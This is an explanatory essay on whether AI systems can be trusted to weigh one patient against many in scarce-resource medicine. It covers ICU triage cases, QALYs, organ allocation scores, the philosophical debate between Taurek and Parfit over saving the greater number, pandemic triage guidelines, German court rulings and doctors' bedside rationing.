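# Can an AI healthcare provider be trusted to weigh one patient against many?

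## What does it mean for an AI system to weigh one patient against many?

Medical training teaches doctors to do their best for the patient in front of them. Hospitals, transplant services and insurers also have to divide beds, organs, staff time and money among many patients, and giving something to one often means another goes without. Computer programs are already used in this process. Some estimate who is likely to die, some rank people on waiting lists, and some answer medical questions in ordinary language. Whether to trust them with the choice itself is a question of medical ethics and law as much as engineering.

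*Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit* (Scully, Goldberg and Sade, 2025) describes the smallest version of this choice, one patient against another. Its fictional Dr Goodwill runs a surgical intensive care unit (ICU). Early one morning a trauma patient takes one of the two beds she had kept for the day's operations, leaving one bed for two cancer patients. Lucille Webster is 70, frail and about to have a lung removed. Her son, a surgeon, has cleared a week of his own patients to be with her. Luis Suarez is 55, has a weak heart, speaks little English and had no insurance when he fell ill. His oesophageal cancer went undiagnosed through more than a year of pain. Their prospects are about equal, and both are near or past the recommended six weeks between drug treatment and surgery.

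Dr Goodwill finds no patient well enough to leave the unit, and both surgeons refuse her request to wait a few days. She has to choose who gets the bed, and the reasons available to her are hardly medical. Scully would give it to Webster, partly because postponing her surgery could also delay her son's patients. Goldberg would give it to Suarez, who would lose more from a delay and might not make it back for a new date. He does not consider the son's patients. Sade, who closes the exchange, allows that Dr Goodwill might simply flip a coin.

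A program's output in the same case would depend on what its designers built it to compute. One that predicts deaths in intensive care would give Dr Goodwill a risk for each patient already on the unit, and a low risk might identify someone who could leave. A similar program would probably give Webster and Suarez nearly equal scores for survival after surgery. If the hospital had set it to award the bed to the higher score, a difference in the second decimal place would decide who got it. If the score counted expected years of life instead, Suarez, who is fifteen years younger, might well get the bed. The son, the late diagnosis and the language barrier would count only if a designer had included them. The designers of a scoring program make most of their trade-offs before any patient arrives, while Dr Goodwill makes hers that morning and has to defend it to two angry colleagues.

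### The basic terms

Triage means deciding which patients to treat first, or at all, when staff cannot treat everyone at once. *The Ethical Way to Say No*, a Society of Critical Care Medicine lecture on rationing in the ICU, gives triage two aims, population health and fairness. It also calls for moving patients from overwhelmed hospitals to ones with free beds before refusing anyone treatment.

Pursuing the health of a population requires an aggregate outcome, which is a result summed over a group of patients, such as lives saved or years of life gained. The choice of unit affects how much each patient counts. Saving a patient of 30 counts the same as saving a patient of 80 if the unit is lives, but usually counts for more if the unit is years.

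Health economists also adjust the years for quality. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life multiplied by a weight on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The *Glossary* of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund, gives a similar definition. A briefing from POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology, gives the example of an invented patient, Helen. Her long-term illness gives her a weight of 0.61, so three more years in that state come to 0.61 × 3 = 1.83 QALYs. A new treatment would raise her weight to 0.97 and give her five years, or 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02. The weights are based on answers to a questionnaire about daily life and the value the public places on those answers. States people consider worse than death get negative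 weights.

A clinician owes duties to each patient individually, and those duties don't obviously allow for adding up benefits across a group. The duty of care is the moral and legal obligation to treat a patient with the skill and attention that a competent clinician would show. The duty of loyalty, which lawyers call a fiduciary duty, is the obligation to put the patient's interests ahead of the clinician's own or a third party's. Dr Goodwill can make sure that both her patients get competent treatment, but she cannot put each of them ahead of the other. The two surgeons are deadlocked because each, out of loyalty to a patient, refuses to give way. *Admission to intensive care*, a paper on decisions about the very old, accepts that fidelity to the individual patient has to give way to some extent when beds run short, and acknowledges that the patients whom the unit turns away will probably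 suffer more illness and more deaths.

Medical ethics usually uses four principles: autonomy (respect for patients' own decisions), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. These principles cover what should count, but not how much. Scully and Goldberg both appeal to autonomy, but on behalf of opposite patients. Aquino and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical guidelines for hard decisions*, reviewed 21 sets of guidelines for ICU triage in the COVID-19 pandemic and found that they offered little or no help on what to do when criteria conflict. Any system that ranks patients has to give the criteria numerical weights, whether or not anyone has argued for those weights.

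### Four settings

Weighing one patient against many is familiar from disasters and pandemics. Medical Xpress (2021) described a COVID-19 protocol with a second phase that gave lower priority to further groups of adults once 95 per cent of critical-care beds were full. Such rules are not always applied. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences published triage guidance in three levels, but *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity* reports that nobody officially applied it, because shortages differed by region and date and because of the possible political consequences.

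There is also no good evidence on which method of allocating critical care works best. In *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026), a 21-member American panel set out to base its advice on studies instead of expert opinion. It could not recommend clinicians' judgement over first come, first served, or a formal triage tool over no tool. A new AI system therefore has no proven human method to displace, but also no agreed standard to meet.

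Hospitals also weigh one patient against others in everyday queues. When a nurse in an emergency department rates a patient as urgent, someone else moves back. Many departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) used the records of 189,167 emergency patients to test how well different information predicted who would go on to intensive care. Models that used vital signs, medical history and the patient's main complaint predicted this better than models that used the index alone. Because the study used past records, it does not show what would happen to patients further back if a department reordered its queue based on these predictions.

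Alarms on a ward also divide staff attention among patients, though few people would call this triage. Software that predicts deterioration alerts staff when a patient's predicted risk passes a set level, called the decision threshold. Suppose the nurses on one shift can respond properly to 20 alerts. A threshold of 10 per cent produces 15 alerts. Lowering it to 5 per cent identifies two more patients in real danger but raises the total to 45 alerts. Those two patients benefit only if a nurse reaches them in time, and responding to the extra alerts leaves nurses less time for everyone else on the ward.

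Formulas for weighing patients against each other are most developed in organ allocation. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the United Kingdom has since 2018 matched most livers from deceased donors to adult patients nationwide, aiming to gain years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme is based on transplant benefit, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant.

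Three invented patients show how that works. Anna would live 4 years without the liver and 4.8 years with it, Ben 1 year without it and 4 years with it, and Carl 3 months without it and 2 years with it. Anna would therefore gain 0.8 years, Ben 3 years and Carl 1.75 years. Ben gets the offer because he would gain the most, although Carl is the sickest and Anna would live longest afterwards.

In the United States, every lung transplant candidate receives one composite score, according to the *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes an earlier version that gave 25 per cent of the points to expected survival on the waiting list over one year and 25 per cent to expected survival over the five years after a transplant. Somebody had to decide that these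 two shares should be equal, because no amount of data could show it.

The last setting is coverage, where an insurer or health service decides what to pay for. NICE divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it brings and compares the result with a threshold. Since April 2026 the threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000, according to POST. At those rates, Helen's 3.02 QALYs would justify an extra cost of £75,500 to £105,700, before any additional weight for severe illness. The money has to come from other NHS care, and some researchers warn that if the threshold is too high, other patients would lose more health than the new treatments add. Those patients are not identified, and no surgeon argues for them.

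### Which systems count as AI here

The term "AI" covers programs that do quite different jobs. One kind, the risk score, estimates the chance of some event for one patient. Hospitals have used risk scores for years. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* lists several, including SOFA and APACHE, and notes that most of the traditional ones rely only on values from the time of admission. The newer model in that paper updates its estimate of death within 48 hours as the stay goes on. A risk score compares patients only when someone uses it to rank them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes this use in American care programmes for high-risk patients, which choose their members by computed risk.

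Allocation formulas go further and rank patients. Many use no machine learning, so some people might not call them AI, but they are included here because they are the clearest working example of a trade-off between patients made by calculation. They also leave the final decision to a doctor. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, explains that a liver is offered to the person with the highest score for that organ, whose doctors then judge whether it is suitable.

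Language models are trained on text, respond to questions and instructions in words, and are very widely used as advisers. The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* cites a finding by the research group KFF that one in three Americans turns to chatbots for medical guidance. A language model can rank patients without anyone building a triage formula into it. A user only has to describe Webster and Suarez and ask it to rank them. No committee voted on the priorities it applies, which come from its training.

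Software is decision support when a clinician sees its output and then makes the decision, and most hospital AI is of this kind. American regulation treats it more lightly than software that deals with patients directly. Under January 2026 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate a program as a medical device if a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations herself, as Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for an AI care company, explained in the Los Angeles Times. Programs that talk to patients with no doctor present, or make recommendations when time is critical, are not exempt. A tool for allocating ICU beds at six in the morning would probably not be exempt either.

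Autonomous clinical AI takes a clinical action without a human approving that particular case. Autonomy comes in degrees (one scale has five levels), and in late 2026 the most autonomous systems are still mostly plans and pilots. The Spokesman-Review reported in mid-2026 that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. Utah has an AI that renews existing prescriptions, but in October a doctor still had to approve each renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). That same month, a second company in Utah began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing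 Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). AI that would manage heart disease by itself is still at the research-funding stage.

None of these pilots involves weighing patients against each other, since giving one person a tube of acne cream doesn't leave less for the next. Good results in them would be little evidence that an AI can decide who should get the last hospital bed.

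### What the question of trust contains

Whether an AI system can be trusted to weigh one patient against many involves several questions, and answering one does not answer the others. One is the moral question of which trade-off is right. Scully and Goldberg disagree about this even though they have the same facts, so a more accurate forecast for either patient would not necessarily bring them to agree. Settling the question also requires an argument about what the bed is for.

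How clinicians make these decisions is a separate matter that researchers can observe. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* examined decisions about older COVID-19 patients in three Swedish hospitals. Of the 239 patients with a recorded decision, only 56 per cent had an explicit justification recorded with it. In discussion, doctors who favoured admission often cited the patient's grit, while the only factor significantly linked to refusal was being 80 or older. Agreement with doctors is therefore a doubtful test of an AI system, because the system might agree with them by also favouring patients who seem to have grit. The system's decisions need to be measured separately, above all in cases where one patient's interests conflict with the group's, because a good average result can hide how the system handles those cases.

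A system that passed every such test might still be the wrong kind of thing to owe a patient loyalty. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* questions whether people can trust a tool in more than a metaphorical sense, because trusting someone includes being ready to feel betrayed. It suggests that reliance is the proper attitude to a tool. On that view, what people really trust are the system's designers and those who use it.

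Those people could also be blamed. A clinician who refuses a patient a bed in a crisis risks a negligence suit, professional discipline or even criminal charges, and Medical Xpress notes that a triage protocol may provide a defence. When AI is used, *Ethics of AI in Medicine* would generally still hold the treating doctor responsible, except where the technology fails in a way she could not have foreseen or discovered. That exception is hard to apply to a ranking, because the software might have worked as its designers intended even if it gave the bed to Webster and Suarez died waiting.

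## Should a scarce treatment go where it saves the most?

A hospital that wants a program to rank patients has to decide what the ranking should achieve. The obvious goal is to send a scarce treatment where it saves the most. Philosophers have debated this goal since the 1960s, mostly using simple cases in which everyone knows who will live and who will die.

### One patient or five

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined doctors about to give one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug. Five more patients then arrive, and a fifth of the dose would save each of them. Foot took it as plain, without argument, that the doctors should save the five, just as they should not spend a whole ward's resources on one man while ambulances bring in the victims of a crash. She was puzzled about why the same doctors may not kill a man to make a serum that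 would save several others. She explained that the drug case is a choice between helping one person and helping five, while making the serum means injuring someone, and people generally have a stronger duty not to injure than to help.

Most triage is a choice about whom to help, so it resembles the drug case. The comparison is less clear when a patient is already on a ventilator, because a doctor who removes it to treat someone with a better prognosis could be either redirecting aid or injuring the first patient. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, report that there is no international consensus on this practice and that it is unlawful in some European countries.

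Ten years later, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek denied what Foot had taken for granted. In his version, the drug's private owner can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. Taurek concluded that the owner has no duty to save the five. He would flip a coin himself if he had no special tie to any of the six, and would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

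Part of Taurek's case is about what people may do for themselves and their friends. He thought that if David owned the drug, David could take it without wronging anyone, and the five would be murderers if they attacked him to get it. If David may put his own life first, a friend who owns the drug may also put David's life first. But a duty to prevent the worse outcome would still apply to an owner who likes David. Taurek inferred that no such duty exists, even for an owner who has never met him.

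Taurek also denied that five deaths add up to a greater loss. If someone tells David that it would be worse for five people to die, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more than one life. Similarly, many people's mild headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire before one because the five are worth more together, but people matter to him because of what each of them stands to lose.

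### Parfit's reply

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answered both arguments. Most people think that a person may favour saving himself, but not that anyone else may therefore favour saving him. Parfit called such permissions agent-relative. He gave the example of two strangers, one who will lose an arm and another who will lose his life. The first may perhaps save his own arm and let the other die. On Taurek's reasoning, a bystander could also choose to save the arm, even if he could save the other man's life without losing anything himself. Taurek accepted this, but few other people would.

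Parfit's reply succeeds for anyone who thinks the bystander must save the life. It applies especially to a doctor handing out a hospital's stock, because she gives up nothing of her own whichever patient she treats. Taurek set aside special obligations, though he allowed that a doctor might have one to her regular patients. Parfit's reply removes an argument against saving the five, but it doesn't provide a reason to save them.

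Parfit argued for saving the larger number on the grounds that pains can be added together. Fifty headaches in one person's life can be worse than a single migraine, although the person never feels all fifty at once. If pains can add up across time, he saw no reason why they could not add up across people. A follower of Taurek can reply that someone who has fifty headaches can complain about all fifty, whereas each of the five people can complain only about one death. Parfit concluded that saving the larger number already shows equal concern, because it gives each life the same weight in the total: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek also appealed to equal concern, but he took it to mean giving each person the same chance, so he would flip a coin.

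Parfit granted in a footnote that tossing a coin has some merit. When only one of two strangers can be saved, a toss gives both a chance without reducing the number saved. Between David and the five, a toss would save three people on average instead of five, and he thought this loss outweighed the gain in fairness. Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that numbers matter, but that a toss may still be right when the two groups differ little in size.

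### Breaking the tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon wanted to justify saving the larger group without adding lives into a total. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, illustrates their reasoning with a medicine that Alan needs all of, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were in danger, the reasons for saving them would balance and the rescuer could choose either. If the rescuer may still choose either side when Christine is also in danger, her presence seems to make no difference, which is unfair to her. Kamm and Scanlon concluded that her claim has to break the tie, so the rescuer must save Bob and Christine.

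Doggett replies that Christine makes a difference even on Taurek's view, because a rescuer who chooses Bob's side now has to save her too. In another of his cases, Fred and George will die without a medicine and Helga will lose a finger. The rescuer can save only one of the two men, but George needs slightly less medicine than Fred, and the leftover would save Helga's finger. Fred and George balance, so Helga's finger ought to break the tie in George's favor, and Fred would die. Kamm herself rejects that result because it would fail to respect Fred. Doggett then asks how big a loss must be to break a tie, and he suspects that people answer by first deciding whom they want to save.

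Tie-breaking is therefore much less secure when patients stand to lose different amounts, as they usually do in a hospital, than when they all stand to lose about the same.

A weighted lottery is a compromise between flipping a coin and saving the larger number. Doggett attributes it to the philosopher Jens Timmermann. Alan would have a one in three chance of being saved, and Bob and Christine would have a two in three chance of being saved together. Each person's presence then changes the odds by the same amount, and Alan still has some chance. Scanlon objected that a rescuer who has already given Alan's claim its full weight has no further reason to draw lots. Christine's need is a reason to save her, and giving her better odds in a draw is a poor substitute. Alan might answer that he would still prefer one chance in three to none.

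### Two doses, three patients

This example shows how these rules apply when losses are unequal and cures are uncertain. A hospital has two doses of a drug and three patients who will die without it. Patient A is 30 and would live another 50 years if cured. She needs both doses, which would give her a 0.8 chance of surviving. Patients B and C are 70 and would each live another 10 years if cured. They need one dose each, which would give each of them a 0.5 chance of surviving.

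Treating A saves 0.8 lives on average, and treating B and C saves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Treating A saves 0.8 × 50 = 40 years of life on average, and treating B and C saves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. A hospital that wants to save the most lives will therefore treat B and C, and one that wants to save the most years will treat A. A's chance of surviving would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 before the two options saved equal years, and treating B and C would then save 1.0 lives on average, compared with 0.2 for treating A.

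The table adds three lotteries, including a coin toss that gives each side an equal chance of the drug and a weighted lottery that gives A's side a one-in-three chance.

| Rule | A's chance of survival | B's and C's chance, each | Expected lives | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Treat B and C | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 25 |
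| Lottery weighted by numbers | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 20 |
| Lottery with equal survival chances | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 21.5 |

The last row is there because "an equal chance" can mean an equal chance of getting the drug or an equal chance of surviving. Taurek wanted to give each person an equal chance to survive, and a fair coin did that in his case because the drug always worked. Here the drug works better for A, so a fair coin gives her a much better chance of surviving than B or C. To give all three the same chance, the hospital would have to hold a lottery in which A's side has 5 chances in 13 of winning.

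Tie-breaking can favour either side. If a claim to life is equally strong at 30 and at 70, and the difference in odds doesn't matter, then A's and B's claims balance and C's breaks the tie in favour of the two older patients. If the strength of a claim depends on what the patient can expect to gain, A's 40 years outweigh B's 5. There is then no tie to break, and A's claim is stronger than each of the others taken separately.

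Taurek made one exception that matters for hospitals. In his example, a Coast Guard captain can rescue either a crowd at the north end of an island or a handful of people at the south end after a volcanic eruption. Taurek accepted that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The ship belongs to all the islanders, and if none of them knew where they would be in an eruption, they could all have agreed in advance to save the larger number, because that policy gave each of them the best chance. They could agree to this without believing that more deaths are worse. They could not all be expected to agree if some already knew they lived in the south.

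A public hospital is more like the Coast Guard than like the private owner of a drug. Suppose people had to choose a rule for the two doses without knowing which of the three patients they would be. Treating B and C would give them a 0.33 chance of surviving, against 0.27 for treating A. But they could expect 3.3 years of life from treating B and C, against 13.3 from treating A. Agreeing on a rule in advance therefore doesn't settle whether to count lives or years. Somebody who already knows that her illness will require a double dose is in the position of an islander from the south.

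### Eight principles

Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel listed eight rival principles, in four groups, in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009). The two-dose case shows how much the principles differ.

Both a lottery and first come, first served can treat people equally. Under first come, first served, A gets the drug only if she arrives before both others, because a single remaining dose is useless to her. If people arrived in random order, she would have a one in three chance, the same as in the weighted lottery. Persad and his co-authors objected that arrival is not random, since well-off and well-informed people tend to reach hospital sooner.

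Priority to the worst off can mean treating the sickest first or the youngest first. All three patients will die without the drug, so sickness hardly separates them, but going by age favours A. Parfit argued, in a case about pain, that finding the worst-off person requires looking at whole lives, including past suffering. By the same reasoning, A, who would die at 30, is worse off than B, who has had 70 years.

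A hospital can also maximise benefit, either by saving the most lives or by favouring patients with the best prognosis, which includes years of life. In the example, these two aims lead to different choices. The last group, social usefulness, gives priority to people whose work will help others, such as a nurse in an epidemic, and to people who have earned it through past service, such as organ donors.

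Persad and his co-authors thought that no single principle was enough. They rejected "sickest first" and "first come, first served", and combined most of the rest in a system they called complete lives. It favours adolescents and young adults over infants and old people, because they have already received years of care and education but have not yet had a full life in which to use them. The system also includes prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in some public health emergencies, usefulness. A's age and prognosis would probably give A priority over two patients of 70, but this is uncertain because the system has no numerical weights.

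Keßler and Krumpal tested whether the public shares these priorities. They asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America which of two hypothetical patients should get the only ventilator. Participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose a patient with an 80 per cent chance of survival than one with a 20 per cent chance. They were 28 points less likely to choose a 75-year-old than a 25-year-old. Whether a patient was already on the ventilator made no difference, although doctors and lawyers disagree sharply about whether it should. The participants came from an online panel and were 36 years old on average, so they may have favoured younger patients more than a more representative sample would. Each choice was between two individual patients, so the answers don't show whether participants would choose one patient over two others.

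### The objection to QALYs

QALYs give less weight to years in poor health. The philosopher John Harris argued in 1987 that this puts disabled people in double jeopardy, because they have a disability and it then lowers their priority for life-saving treatment. Suppose two 40-year-olds need the same ventilator and would each live another 30 years with it. One has a spinal injury and a quality weight of 0.7. Saving her brings 21 QALYs and saving the other brings 30, so she doesn't get the ventilator, even if she values her life just as much. Old people also get lower priority, because they have fewer years left.

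Defenders reply that a QALY measures how much health a treatment adds, not the value of the person. Treatments that relieve a disability score well for the same reason. Peter Singer and colleagues argued in 1995 that people who didn't know whether they would become disabled would want resources to go where they produced the most health. This is the same kind of advance agreement as Taurek's, and it has the same weakness. Many people already know they are disabled and can see that the rule will work against them in an emergency.

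The reply is stronger for age. Anyone who reaches old age was young first, so a rule that favours the young can treat everybody alike over a lifetime. Some ethicists add that each person deserves a "fair innings", meaning a reasonable chance to reach a normal lifespan, which B and C have had. B and C might still object that no such rule was there to help them when they were 30.

The objection has little force when a health service compares two drugs for the same condition. It is strongest when a hospital must choose between people whose lives are at stake, but the hospital can leave quality of life out of that decision. Keßler and Krumpal report that ethicists give future quality of life low priority in emergencies, partly because staff have too little time and information to predict it. In the two-dose case, leaving it out would rarely change the result. Even if B and C were in full health,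 A's quality weight would have to fall below 0.25 for B and C to come out ahead on QALYs.

Counting years of life without adjusting for their quality still disadvantages patients whose disabilities shorten their lives. A hospital that considers only the chance of surviving the present illness avoids most of this problem, but it will still rank a disabled patient lower if the disability makes that illness more dangerous.

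### The rule of rescue

People feel a strong duty to save an identifiable person from imminent death, even when the same resources would save more lives elsewhere. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen named this the rule of rescue in 1986. The rule doesn't help in choosing between A, B and C, who are all identifiable and dying. But suppose A is on the ward on Monday, and the hospital expects two patients like B and C by Friday without knowing who they will be. The rule of rescue would favour giving A both doses on Monday.

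In 1990 the American state of Oregon ranked treatments for its public insurance scheme largely by cost-effectiveness. Its draft list put capping a tooth just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. Tooth caps are so cheap that the money for one operation would pay for a great many of them. People found the ranking absurd, and the state reworked its method. One defence of their reaction, Taurek's, is that no number of sore teeth adds up to anyone's death. Parfit offered another explanation, that a person facing a much greater loss may have the more urgent claim even if the total on the other side is larger.

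Neither defence helps when lives are at stake on both sides. By Friday we will know who Friday's patients are, and their deaths will be no less bad because nobody could identify them on Monday. NICE took roughly this view in its 2008 guidance on social value judgements and declined to adopt the rule of rescue, because other people might then go without the care they need. A program can include Friday's patients in its calculation as easily as Monday's if its designers want it to, but this is much harder for a doctor standing beside A's bed.

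### What institutions chose

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, most institutions that took a position said they would maximise benefit. Aquino and colleagues reviewed 21 guidelines from 13 countries, not including the United States. Of the fifteen that stated a broad ethical approach, thirteen committed to maximising benefit for the greatest number and four to patient-centred care.

Those figures overlap because three bodies, including the Spanish health ministry and a German association of intensive-care doctors, committed themselves to both. The Spanish ministry promised vital care to every critically ill person. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients cannot keep that promise and also do the most good with it. The thirteen commitments are good evidence of what professional bodies and governments were willing to sign, but nine of the 21 guidelines did not explain how their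 conclusions were reached. "Maximise benefit" is also compatible with either treating A or treating B and C.

Any such commitment depends on knowing who will live. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* (Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues, 2020) examined 52 sets of triage criteria and collected tests of how well they predicted death. The usual measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. The results ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. One Ontario protocol for an influenza pandemic would have given some patients only palliative care. In studies of patients who fitted this category, between 27 and 75 per cent survived.

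Errors of that size can change the decision when the options are close. B and C together lead A by 1.0 to 0.8 in expected lives, but that lead disappears if each has a 0.4 chance of survival instead of 0.5. A's lead in years would hardly change. Ten of the 29 step-by-step protocols in the review by Fiest and colleagues had a further rule for cases the main criteria could not separate. Five of the ten used fair innings and three used random selection, so methods like Taurek's coin toss are used in practice to break ties.

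German law shows how hard it is to make even a narrow rule last. In June 2020, according to Human Rights Watch (2022), nine people with disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the lack of federal rules on triage put them at risk of discrimination. The court agreed in an order of 16 December 2021. In the headnotes, published as *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), it derived from the constitution a duty to protect disabled people from disadvantage in triage, including disadvantage caused by third parties. It let parliament decide how to do so.

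Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Protection against Infection Act. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. They could not count age, disability, quality of life or longer-term life expectancy, and they could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another. Under that rule, A's fifty years would have been irrelevant. She would probably still have come first, because her 0.8 chance of survival is higher than the 0.5 that B and C each have when doctors compare patients one at a time.

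Doctors challenged the law, and the court struck the rule down in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. The Library of Congress, in *Germany* (2025), reports that the court based its decision on doctors' constitutional freedom to practise their occupation. The law firm Heuking, in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), explains that a restriction on that freedom may in principle be permissible, but that the federal government had no power to pass this one. The federal and state commissioners for disabled people, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), also stress that the court ruled on formal grounds and did not consider the substance. They called on the Länder, Germany's 16 states, to agree on uniform rules. The decision is therefore no evidence that short-term survival is the wrong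 criterion, or that doctors should count years instead.

### Writing a rule down

Someone who has to write a rule must decide how to weigh lives against years. Suppose a hospital scores each option by its expected life-years and adds a bonus for every expected survivor. With a bonus of 150 years, A scores 40 + 0.8 × 150 = 160, and B and C together also score 10 + 1.0 × 150 = 160. The hospital would choose A if the bonus were any smaller, and B and C if it were any larger.

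A doctor can treat A, or B and C, without naming such a figure. A hospital that hands the decision to a separate triage team can also leave the figure vague, though the team will have to settle it case by case. A program that calculates scores can't run without the number. A language model may have no such number written anywhere, but researchers can estimate one from its answers.

The philosophical dispute does rule out some ways of defending the number. A designer can't say only that the program saves the most, because each option in the two-dose case does that by some measure. It also isn't enough that people would have agreed to the rule without knowing their own circumstances, if some of them already know. Patients who need double doses, and people whose disabilities shorten their lives, can work out in advance that they will lose under the rule. The nine people who went to the German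 court in 2020 did so without waiting for a shortage.

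## How do clinicians weigh their own patient against others?

Hospitals were dividing beds and drugs among patients long before scoring programs existed, and they mostly left the decisions to doctors and nurses. Medical ethics focuses those doctors on one patient at a time. The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted the Declaration of Geneva, a pledge for the profession, in 1948. In the current wording, from 2017, doctors promise to make their patient's health and well-being their "first consideration". The pledge leaves room for other considerations, and the preamble to the WMA's *International Code of Medical Ethics*, revised in 2022, lists duties to "society as a whole" alongside duties to patients.

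In *The Doctor's Master* (1984), Norman Levinsky, an American professor of medicine, argued that doctors must do everything they believe may benefit each patient, whatever it costs. This was stricter than Howard Hiatt's 1975 position that a doctor must do all that is "permitted" for a patient, which allows somebody else to set limits. On Hiatt's wording, a health service may refuse to buy a drug, but a doctor may not withhold a drug the service has bought.

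Peter Ubel, an American physician, explained the reasons for this ideal before attacking it in *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration* (2002). Patients know less than their doctors, depend on them for prescriptions and procedures, and have a great deal to lose. A car mechanic also knows more than his customers, but the stakes are lower and nobody expects him to put their interests ahead of his own. Patients who suspect that a doctor is saving money on them may also stop mentioning symptoms or risky habits, and their care will suffer. The money saved may go to an insurer's shareholders instead of other patients.

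### The case for rationing at the bedside

Bedside rationing occurs when a clinician withholds a useful treatment from a patient to save resources for others. Ubel and his colleague Susan Goold set three conditions for it: the patient gets less than the best available care, the purpose is to save society's resources, and the clinician controls the decision. In Ubel's example, a doctor treats Ms Johnson's acid reflux with cimetidine, although omeprazole would probably work better, because he thinks omeprazole costs too much as a first treatment. If Ms Johnson were paying the difference herself, he might just be saving her money. If her health plan required the cheaper drug first, the plan would be rationing, not the doctor.

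Ubel asked how a health plan could control its spending if all its doctors refused to ration. It could require patients to try the cheaper drug first, but it would then need records of what they had taken elsewhere, an appeals process, a definition of severe reflux, and an exception for stomach infections that need the more expensive one. It could instead require a specialist to approve each prescription, but at one institution where Ubel worked, the specialists got so tired of the phone calls that they told their colleagues to write down an approval whenever they wanted one. Doctors also got around the ranked list of treatments in Oregon's public insurance scheme. The scheme would pay for patients who had several unfunded diagnoses, so doctors found extra ones. According to Ubel, the scheme had not saved any money.

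This is good evidence that rules fail when doctors won't cooperate with them. It is weaker evidence that doctors would ration fairly if left to themselves, since they might give the cheaper drug more often to patients who don't know to ask for the other one. Much of the example's appeal also depends on Ms Johnson risking only some more heartburn. An intensive care bed is a harder case because the patient who goes without may die, but it is easier in that the bed goes to another patient, which removes the worry about shareholders.

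A Physician Charter, backed by organisations representing more than half of American doctors, makes the patient's welfare a fundamental principle and also commits doctors to cost-effective use of limited resources. Smith (2011), a lawyer who opposes rationing, argued that nobody can keep both commitments. In Relias Media's *Ethics in forefront of move to control medical costs*, Dwyer answers this kind of objection by arguing that undivided loyalty is a model borrowed from criminal defence, where a lawyer speaks for one client, and that doctors "always have more than one patient". Dwyer's point certainly applies to Dr Goodwill, who is responsible for everyone on her unit, but it applies less to the two surgeons who each want her last bed.

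### What doctors report

In a survey that Samia Hurst and colleagues published in 2006, 56 per cent of 656 general internists in Norway, Switzerland, Italy and the United Kingdom reported rationing care, most often because the expected benefit was small. Fewer than half of the doctors approached had replied, so the true share could be higher or lower. Self-reports probably also miss some cases. For example, doctors sometimes say they withhold nothing when they prescribe the cheaper reflux drug, because most patients do perfectly well on it. Ubel rejected this reasoning because the doctor doesn't know in advance which patients those will be.

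Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026) asked about much larger losses in *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*. They interviewed 26 physicians in Germany, 14 military and 12 civilian, to find out whether the two groups reason differently about triage. Military doctors have to put their own protection first, and they described the strain of treating someone they had recently eaten with, but the two groups' ethical reasoning was much the same. Both accepted harm to individual patients to save as many people as possible, and many physicians used a version of the phrase "do the most for the most". They rejected lotteries and first come, first served as unprofessional, so few of them would have supported Taurek's coin toss.

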